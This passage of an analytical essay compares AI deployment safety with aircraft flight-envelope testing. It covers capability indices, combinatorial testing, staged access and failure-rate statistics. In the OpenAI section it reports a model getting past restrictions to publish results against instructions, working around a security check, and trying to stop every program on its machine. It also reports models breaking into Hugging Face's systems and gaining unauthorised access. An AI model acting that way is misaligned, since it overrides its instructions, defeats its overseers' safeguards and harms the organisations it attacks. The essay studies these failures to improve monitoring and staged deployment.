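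The large component may reflect something other than ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that in such data it is largely a proxy for the size of the language model. When Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size feeds into several abilities, the dominant factor disappeared. For the newest language models, whose sizes are mostly secret, Zhu finds that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Developers have been increasing size, data and training effort together, and as long as they continue, the abilities that improve together will look like one ability.

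The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for rating what each test question demands, gives a more basic reason for the disagreement. These analyses detect only differences between models, so they miss any ability that every model has or that no model has. Human abilities have a stable structure, so psychologists can test one generation and apply the result to the next, but AI models change every few months and the benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks. For a safety team, the most serious limitation is that a dangerous ability can't appear as an axis until some model acquires it.

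Adding people to the table reveals an axis that is hard to see from the models' scores alone. Highly skilled people from other fields score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the best model scores about 95%. On some visual puzzles, ordinary people get almost everything right and many models do badly. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test. A four-axis extension of Epoch's index, fitted in August 2026, therefore includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. Its axes are roughly abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The best models are above every human group in scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

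The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does, but only 6% of the cells in its table contain scores. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes until the modellers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, runs with three axes still produced different results, so the number four is partly a product of the modellers' choices.

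### Ability and danger

Four or even eight axes would be few enough to chart, but they would measure ability, and a safety team needs to know what determines harm.

Shah and colleagues divide severe risks into four types by cause. In misuse, a person directs the model to do harm. In misalignment, the model knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. A mistake is harm that the model did not foresee, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The same model could be involved in all four. In the power grid example, the harm depends on the condition of the line and on whether the agent is allowed to load it, which benchmark scores don't measure.

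A model's dispositions matter as well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. More ability helps with a task or makes no difference, but a propensity can do harm when it is too weak and also when it is too strong. Their formula for the chance of success is

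P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, σ is the logistic curve used in the capability index, and A scales the peak to 100%. Suppose θ measures caution about risk, and the range that suits one choice between gambles runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1.65, a model in the middle of the range always succeeds, a model at either edge succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model one unit too cautious succeeds about 17% of the time.

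Similarly, an aircraft can fly too slowly or too fast. But the safe range of airspeed changes little between flights, while the right amount of caution depends on the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from ability and propensity together than from either alone. They used simple multiple-choice questions and mild traits, such as a preference for red over blue, so the result doesn't show that anyone can measure a tendency to deceive in the same way.

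Dispositions are also easy to change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes moving a model along these scales using only a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or customer writes. The same model can therefore have different positions on a scale in different products.

Models with greater general ability can behave less safely in some respects. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared chat models' general ability with their results on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer. Knowledge of ethics rose with ability, with a correlation of 0.82. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell with ability (−0.67), as did restraint in text-based games that reward harmful behaviour (−0.50). These were 2024 models, and later training may have changed the direction of these correlations. Even among the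 models tested, general ability accounted for only about 45% of the differences in sycophancy rank, so a developer could not have relied on it alone to predict this habit.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose five variables, such as speed, altitude, weight, load and flap position, describe a flight condition, and engineers divide each into ten levels. That gives 100,000 combinations. The US Air Force programme that needed 2,199 structural test points flew about 2% of that number.

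Such sparse testing is reasonable because the pressure of the air on a wing is proportional to ρv², where ρ is the air's density and v is the aircraft's speed through it. Where the air is half as dense, the pressure on an aircraft's wing at 283 knots is the same as it was at 200 knots lower down. One measurement therefore gives information about many combinations of speed and altitude, although engineers have to correct for other effects, especially near the speed of sound.

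An AI model's situation is harder to describe with a few continuous variables than an aircraft's. Many of its features are either present or absent, such as whether the model can send email, whether a person will check the result, whether a document it reads contains instructions from a stranger, and whether its last attempt failed. Thirty such features give 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. Testers can't try a halfway point between having email access and not having it, and they have no accepted rule for predicting how a model will behave in one combination from its behaviour in neighbouring ones.

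The total overstates the difficulty if most features don't matter to a given failure. Suppose a failure occurs whenever certain features have certain values, and testers choose situations at random, with each feature equally likely to be present or absent.

| Features that must coincide | Share of situations that cause the failure | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
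| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | about 3.1 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | about 3.2 billion |

An automated test programme could easily find failures that need five features to coincide, and probably those that need ten, but not those that need thirty. If the model failed only 1% of the time when the features coincided, the number of tests needed for ten features would rise from about 3,100 to about 310,000. The testers must also have thought of the relevant features. Engineers know from theory which variables affect a wing, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI models.

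The closest thing to one is ADeLe. It rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and various kinds of knowledge, and measures how far up each scale a model can go. It compares the two to estimate the model's chance of success on a question it has never seen. The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models by checking how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. It did so 73% to 85% of the time for unfamiliar types of task, compared with 50% for guessing. The method does interpolate, and it is more useful than a single index. However, the models are now old, and ordering up to 27% of such pairs wrongly makes the method far less accurate than engineers expect an aerodynamic model to be. It also predicts success at a task rather than harm.

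### Where the envelope would end

A flight test team that pauses at 80% of the design load knows what 100% is, because engineers built the structure to bear the full load.

AI has no agreed equivalent. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would stop present methods at human ability, so they treat much greater ability as a serious possibility. They point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, whose ability in that field far exceeds any person's. AI systems could also achieve results that no human organisation could match by using ordinary human skills at much greater speed and scale. Their plan covers systems up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. A model could pass that level without anyone having designed for more capable systems.

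The benchmarks' upper limits are limits of the tests rather than of AI capability. Krakauer fitted growth curves to record scores over time. The curves for a general knowledge test and a science test level off at 94% and 92%, while the curve for a programming test levels off at 104%, which is higher than any model can score.

The absence of a ceiling on ability does limited damage to the analogy, because an aircraft's speed limit is set by the strength of its airframe rather than by the air. A developer could similarly base its design limit on its safeguards, such as the most skilful deception that a monitor can reliably catch, and keep its models below that level. It would need to measure the strength of the safeguards and the ability of the model in the same units. Shah and colleagues say that supervision becomes harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens, but they don't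 give a figure for how wide it can be.

Another reply is that people can impose a boundary by deciding what a model may be used for. O'Connor's envelope was partly set this way, and Shah and colleagues would restrict models with dangerous capabilities to approved users and purposes. If deployment rules fix 24 of the 30 features, the other six give only 64 combinations, and a team could test each one many times. The boundary is firmest when it limits what the model can do as well as what people may ask. A model that reads invoices and can only choose one of ten account codes can make expensive mistakes, but it can't attack a power station, however capable it is.

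Restricting a general-purpose model to listed uses removes most of its value, because customers pay for a system that can take on tasks nobody listed in advance. Even with fixed permissions, a model that accepts free text and runs programs can face an enormous number of situations. Enforcement is also weaker than in aviation. A pilot who exceeds the speed limit risks destroying the aircraft and dying, whereas a model works just as well outside its permitted uses, and the person who misuses it may profit. If someone steals the model, the restrictions may no longer apply. A rule about use therefore gives testers an envelope for a particular deployment, which they have to redraw whenever the developer adds a tool or admits a new group of users.

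## Widening access and permissions in stages

A developer can widen a new model's exposure in stages, though it can't release the model's abilities a portion at a time. For instance, it can offer the model to a few employees at first and have them approve whatever it does. If nothing goes wrong, the developer admits more people and removes some of the restrictions. The model stays the same throughout, whereas OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 used four models of different sizes. The developer has to keep the model on its own computers, because it can't recall published weights.

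Exposure is the candidate control parameter most like a throttle. The developer chooses the level before each step, can hold it there while testing continues, and can usually lower it the same day.

### What a developer can raise

Exposure consists of several quantities, and a developer can adjust some of them more finely than others.

| Part of exposure | Small steps possible? | Who sets it | What to measure at each step |
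|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Yes | Developer, sometimes a government | Harmful incidents per thousand tasks |
| Kind of user | No | Developer, sometimes a government | Attempts at misuse, and how many succeed |
| Tools and permissions | Rarely | Developer, customer and user | Attempts to act outside the permissions |
| Length of unsupervised running | Yes | Developer and user | Failures per hour, early and late in a run |
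| Share of decisions a person checks | Yes | Developer, customer or regulator | How often the person disagrees with the model |

Permissions usually change in jumps, although a developer can make some jumps smaller, for example by letting a model draft emails first and then send them only to colleagues. Admitting a new kind of user is also a jump, because criminals who attack hospitals ask a model for different things than the security engineers who defend them, no matter how many engineers the developer admits first.

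Where small steps are possible, they may still need to be uneven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its decisions and that a person who checks a decision catches 90% of such mistakes. If people check a share s of the decisions, the rate of mistakes that get through is

1% × (1 − 0.9s)

The rate of harm is 0.10% when every decision is checked. Checking only 90% of decisions nearly doubles it, to 0.19%. Going from checking 10% to checking none raises it by only about a tenth, from 0.91% to 1%. A careful developer would therefore take its smallest steps when it first starts to relax the checks.

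The risk of longer running times is harder to extrapolate. If a model had a constant 1% chance of doing something harmful in each hour, an eight-hour run would carry a risk of about 8%, and testers could calculate the risk of long runs from short ones. But the chance per hour may rise as a run goes on, because the model has had time to try more approaches and may have lost track of its early instructions. Doubling the number of users and the running time at the same time also quadruples the hours of activity, and if failures follow, the developer won't know which change caused them.

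### How OpenAI paused a long-running model

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published an unusually full account of how it increased a model's exposure, found a problem and reduced the exposure again. The general-purpose model was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to the model and monitored its actions.

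Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions to post them openly. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this, so a half-hour test would have shown nothing wrong. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. It disclosed this in its messages to the user.

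OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were inadequate because they checked actions one at a time, and a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false.

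OpenAI then put the model, with the new safeguards, back into a small set of the internal situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By the time it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

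The replay is like a flight test team's return to the test point that went wrong. It is weaker evidence than repeating a test point in flight, because the model doesn't do the same thing every time and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly. The company had also designed the safeguards around these incidents, so the replay tested them on the failures they were most likely to catch. The weeks of renewed use are better evidence about failures nobody had thought of.

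### Whether the failures were simply mild

OpenAI believes iterative deployment worked, because limited use exposed the problem before more people had access. That is fair. A developer that had gone straight from evaluations to a public launch would have faced the same problem with many more people exposed to it.

But the worst public consequence was that a useful technique for training small language models was published early. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already copied the idea. The new safeguards missed some low-severity actions, including a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. A pause comes after the first failure, so the method works if the company can survive that failure, and this case provides no evidence that it could.

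Other events at OpenAI in July support this less favourable reading. The day after the company published its account, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, in a separate incident, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model used only internally, during cybersecurity evaluations that the company believed it had cut off from the internet.

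The model had no customers and no authorised internet access, so its nominal exposure was about as low as possible. But OpenAI had left off many of the protections it applies to its products because it wanted to measure the model's full ability. It later found that running a model with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Developers treat internal testing as the safest part of the envelope, but in this case it was in one respect more dangerous than public use.

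The models had also gained access that nobody gave them. A test pilot can take the control parameter for granted because an aircraft doesn't open its own throttle, but a developer has to check that a model's actual exposure still matches what the developer chose.

OpenAI had a chance to intervene earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June but that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A team had seen similar behaviour a month before. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

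The new rule is much closer to flight test practice than the June judgement was, because it fixes the response in advance and makes stopping the default. It would have stopped the evaluation only if the June alert had been rated severe enough. Together, the two cases suggest that limited use is a good way to find failures when someone is watching closely and the failures are small enough to learn from.

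### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models over several months, starting inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that early signs during training pointed to a very capable model. The company wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems, so for the first time it reviewed a model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

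Testing then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, but would offer it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this, so the company limited access based on its judgement about one model, not a threshold it had set beforehand.

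Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every measure, yet rated its misalignment risk, though still very low, as higher than that of earlier models. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time causes ten times the expected damage per task. The acceptable number of users can therefore shrink even as the failure rate falls.

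Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to nearly 50 partners and then invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to lift some of those safeguards for that model.

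Mythos 5 later became unavailable for a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved the restoration and lifted export controls. Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

Giving different kinds of users different access is sensible, since a security engineer needs abilities that most of the public can do without. As a test sequence, though, the release of Fable 5 changed three things at once. Anthropic introduced a new model and new safeguards while expanding access from about 200 organisations to anyone who wanted the model. What it had learned from its partners' use of Mythos Preview applied to Fable 5 only as far as the two models behaved alike, and those partners had little reason to attack the safeguards that would protect the public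 version.

The sequence from restricted to general release took nine weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that the general release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. This is a reason to want someone besides the developer to decide when exposure may increase, though it doesn't show that the listing influenced the timing.

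### A prescribing pilot in Utah

A far less powerful system is going through a more explicit sequence. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes skin treatments to adults with mild or moderate acne. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the stages:

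| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | No number given | Review a sample every week |

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports looser review intervals, at least weekly in the second stage and monthly for a 10% sample in the third. It also lists the conditions for advancing, including 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

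This is close to a continuation criterion. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, which gives the company a prediction, and the limit is just below that rate. With only 100 patients, the comparison is rough. If the long-run agreement rate were exactly 96%, the system would fall short of 95 agreements in 100 about one time in five. If the rate were 90%, the system would pass about 6% of the time.

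Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence that the system is safe by itself, because physicians correct its mistakes before they reach anyone. Only the agreement rate gives much indication of how the system would have done without them. The next stage removes the physicians' advance approval, so it increases exposure more than any other stage in the programme.

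Nolla can't change the sequence alone, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment. It lasts 12 months and confines the company to the services in its proposal. In a separate pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions, the office rightly raises the required agreement rate as physicians become less involved, from more than 98% over the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, to more than 99% over the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

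Widening permissions in stages can be slow, as an earlier pilot run by Doctronic shows. About three months after it began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every prescription renewal. Anthropic took less time than that to expand access from 50 partners to the general public.

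The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such programmes lead towards human review that is "episodic rather than continuous". The stages are meant to reduce review in this way, so the objection can't be decisive by itself. It is strongest when a programme relaxes its checks after very few cases, because a few cases can establish little, as a short calculation shows.

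### How much a clean record shows

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

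| Uses without a failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |

If Nolla's first 100 patients have no serious reactions, the true rate could still be 3%. After 600 patients with no serious reactions, it could still be 0.5%. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose dangers doctors know well.

Suppose a frontier model with a vast number of users has a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. The failure has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but if customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Many rare failures will therefore appear for the first time after general release, even if the developer tests honestly and the model behaves the same for everyone.

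Developers can also use the rule to judge the size of a step. If n uses have gone well and the next stage involves m uses, the expected number of failures in that stage could be as high as 3m/n. That means up to 30 failures if the next stage has ten times as many uses, and up to three if it has the same number. A company that can tolerate 30 wrongly formatted invoices can widen access tenfold at a time. If one failure would be a catastrophe, and the developer wants to expect no more than 0.01 of them, the next stage can have at most n/300 uses, so it would have to be far smaller than the stage before it. A clean record alone therefore can't rule out catastrophic failures, however gradually the developer widens access. The developer would also need some other reason to think the failure rate was much lower than the record could show, as engineers have when they calculate the damping of a wing.

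The upper limit on the failure rate is often higher than 3/n. A thousand nearly identical requests from one customer aren't independent, so they count as fewer than a thousand trials. If reviewers examine a random 10% of cases and have no other way of learning about failures, the limit is ten times as high. The rule also doesn't apply to people deliberately looking for a weakness, since they don't choose their requests at random. In the Doctronic pilot, outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use, although ordinary patients had reported no serious incidents.

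New groups of users raise a similar difficulty. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Hundreds of uneventful adult cases would be relevant to that decision, but regulators could not simply add them to the sample size for younger patients.

### Starting again with each model

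A record without serious failures applies only to the model that produced it. Suppose a group of partners gives a model 20,000 tasks a day for nine weeks and sees no serious failures. Those 1.26 million tasks put an upper bound of about 2.4 in a million on the model's serious failure rate. When the developer replaces the model, that bound doesn't carry over, because the new model hasn't completed any tasks.

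The developer keeps some of what it gained from the earlier sequence. OpenAI can test every later model with the evaluations it built from its long-running model's failures, and it will still have its monitor, its procedures for pausing, and staff who know what to look for. These make the early stages of the next sequence faster and safer, but they mostly protect against failures that have already happened.

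Mythos 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. At that pace, a developer that needed six months to move from internal use to general access, with good evidence at each stage, would have a stronger model ready before it was halfway through. It could finish the sequence and sell an outdated product in the meantime, or start the new model at a level of exposure that only the old one had cleared. The second option is tempting when the two models seem alike, but its risk depends on how much they actually differ.

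## How large the steps between models are

A developer's findings about one model apply to the next only to the extent that the two are similar. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability rises without large jumps, and Mowshowitz doubts it. The disagreement has lasted partly because the same improvement can look gradual on one test and sudden on another.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences. On a typical emergent task, models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and then do much better. The examples in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) include multi-step reasoning and some specialised programming tasks. A developer that tested only the smaller models would have had no warning that larger ones would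 have these abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps come from how the tasks are scored. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, a test that gives credit only for a perfect result will record a success rate of p¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
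| 50% | 0.1% | |
| 65% | 1.3% | 1 point |
| 80% | 11% | 9 points |
| 95% | 60% | 49 points |

The model's success rate on each step, p, rises by 15 percentage points from each row to the next, but most of the gain on the whole task comes at the end of the table. The score on the whole task is p¹⁰, which has a slope of 10p⁹, so raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about 6.3 points when p is 0.95.

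According to Shah and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the apparent sudden jumps in ability in one large collection of language tasks came from all-or-nothing scores. When they instead measured how many corrections an answer needed, or how much probability the model gave to the right option, the curves became smoother and easier to predict. Wide gaps between models can also make a smooth curve look broken, as when five models are spread over many orders of magnitude of computation.

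Shah and colleagues concede, however, that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a cyberattack that is nine-tenths complete doesn't work. They add that it isn't clear anyone can predict this score from the smoother one, and that researchers may choose the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Converting the smoother score with the formula p¹⁰ relies on errors being independent. If a model gets every step wrong in a fifth of its attempts and every step right in the rest, it succeeds at 80% of the steps and 80% of the whole tasks, while the formula gives 11% for whole tasks.

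Some jumps in ability remain even under a better score. Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that on certain tasks the ability appeared only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, and that continuous scores did not remove this threshold. This helps developers because they can watch the loss fall during training, but someone has to train a model past the threshold once to find out where it is.

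Researchers also disagree about what causes the jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes GPT-3's new behaviours as evidence that a model's internal workings cross thresholds, as water does when it freezes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a more ordinary explanation, in which larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt. A test that depends on that skill would show a jump once the skill was good enough.

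Some jumps come from how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Models improved at this sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, not gradually as the models grew. A tester who didn't use that prompt would have missed the jump, however smooth the score they tracked.

### The case for smooth general progress

Shah and colleagues base their argument more on general ability than on single tasks, and begin with the history of technology. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched for sudden leaps in quantities that people were trying to improve. They found several that were each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but concluded that such a leap in AI is fairly unlikely.

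Shah and colleagues attribute this to the division of large research efforts into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Good and bad luck partly cancel if each solution instead adds separately to the total. Relative to its size, the total of 100 equal, independent contributions varies only a tenth as much as a single contribution.

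One group of researchers extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in training compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another group predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. A 20-point error is too large to be much use to a flight test team, but it is still much smaller than a jump from chance-level scores to mastery.

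Performance on single tasks rises less smoothly, though most of the reported jumps are below 50 points. The few leaps from chance to above 90% that Shah and colleagues mention include GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on a task that a competition had selected to trip up language models. Each came with roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, which is about 1.7 of the fourfold steps Anthropic once used. A developer that kept to those steps would therefore have tested at least one model in between.

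Most of this evidence comes from experiments that changed only the scale and held the prompts and tools fixed. Shah and colleagues accept that gains from better tools might be more abrupt, and that a radically new training technique could start well above the old curve, though they consider the second unlikely.

### The measured advance of Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a larger jump than most earlier releases. To measure the jump, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted its best models' scores over time and fitted one straight line up to a breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio, which is the later slope divided by the earlier one, was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three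 previous models was the breakpoint.

A lasting change of pace isn't needed to produce such figures. Suppose the model at the breakpoint is exactly on the old trend, and the new one arrives T months later with an extra g months' worth of progress. A line through the two rises by T + g months' worth of progress in T months, so

slope ratio = 1 + g/T

If capability jumps once by six months' worth of progress and the pace is the same before and after, the ratio depends only on where the analyst puts the breakpoint.

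| Months between breakpoint and new model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 |

These figures resemble Anthropic's, so the result of Anthropic's test fits a single jump about as well as it fits an acceleration. Only results from later models could show which it was.

Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks. Few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capability accurately, and a different reasonable selection could have given the model's strengths more or less weight. When Anthropic repeated the calculation on random subsets of the benchmarks, the error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large. It concluded that the capability trend for its models had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method.

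The choice of comparison models matters as much. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's chart, which contains only Anthropic's models. Against the best models from all developers, it was one or two months ahead, with estimates ranging from a month behind to 4.5 months ahead. The comparison slightly favoured Mythos Preview because it used that model's announcement date but the others' general release dates.

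If both figures are right, Shah and colleagues' argument that luck cancels out applies better to the whole industry than to one company. Public benchmark charts average over many research groups, but a safety team has to deal with whatever model its own company has just trained.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. The company admits that this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the research details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

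Research effort is one of the inputs in DeepMind's continuity premise, so a jump caused by research doesn't necessarily contradict it. But nobody can measure research effort well enough to tell whether this jump was disproportionately large for the effort behind it. If any surprise can be attributed to good research, the premise is compatible with almost any jump, and a developer couldn't use it to predict the size of the next one.

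### Whether the cyber results were a jump

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at hacking. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to do something an attacker wants. Anthropic then made the task into a test of 250 trials on part of the browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview could pick out the most useful flaws and exploit them very reliably. Almost every success used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two.

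This is very close to the leap from inability to reliability that Shah and colleagues say a developer can't afford.

*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis, found no large jump. It pooled several cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend and no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its best evidence was CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 82%.

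In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, earlier comparisons missed Mythos Preview's lead partly because some testers had used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, and Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was one of them.

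In three of ten attempts, the stronger version also completed the harder of two simulated network attacks built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The sceptical analysis had recorded no model doing this. So an all-or-nothing score can create the appearance of a jump, and a test that is too easy can hide a real jump.

Epoch AI couldn't tell how large the advance was in finding flaws, which is a separate skill. In May, 21 organisations reported serious flaws at 3.6 times the 2025 rate, but Anthropic's programme had also provided up to $100 million of computing credits for the search. In curl, a harder test because the software is heavily audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

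An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. According to Epoch AI, earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The clearest jump came in exploiting them, which had been holding attackers back. Shah and colleagues worry less about jumps in a single ability, but that is little reassurance when the ability is the one attackers lacked.

### The models that followed

The models after Mythos Preview did not rise further and further above the old trend, as they should have if it had started a faster one. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were weaker models and were on the old trend. Claude Mythos 5, in June, was above it by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic took as evidence against compounding gains. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the advance roughly on-trend. It said the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's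 abilities, so its judgement relied partly on information from Anthropic.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5 and was the first Opus model above the old trend. The company found no sign of further acceleration but called the evidence inconclusive. By September it had another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and gave these scores for the three models on its index.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
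|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the whole trend upwards once, without permanently speeding it up. This is the best reading of the figures, but they are rough. Each step in the table is a little over one point, and the intervals are nine to 11 points wide. The differences between models are somewhat more certain than those widths suggest, because the models share benchmarks. Even so, a developer that wanted to limit each release to a gain of five points would struggle to show that it had done so.

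The reading also affects how to interpret METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025. Progress over a period that includes the Mythos Preview jump will look fast even if nothing else has changed. A single jump worth six months of progress, added to 12 months at the earlier rate, gives a ratio of 1.5, which is inside METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 but below its central figure.

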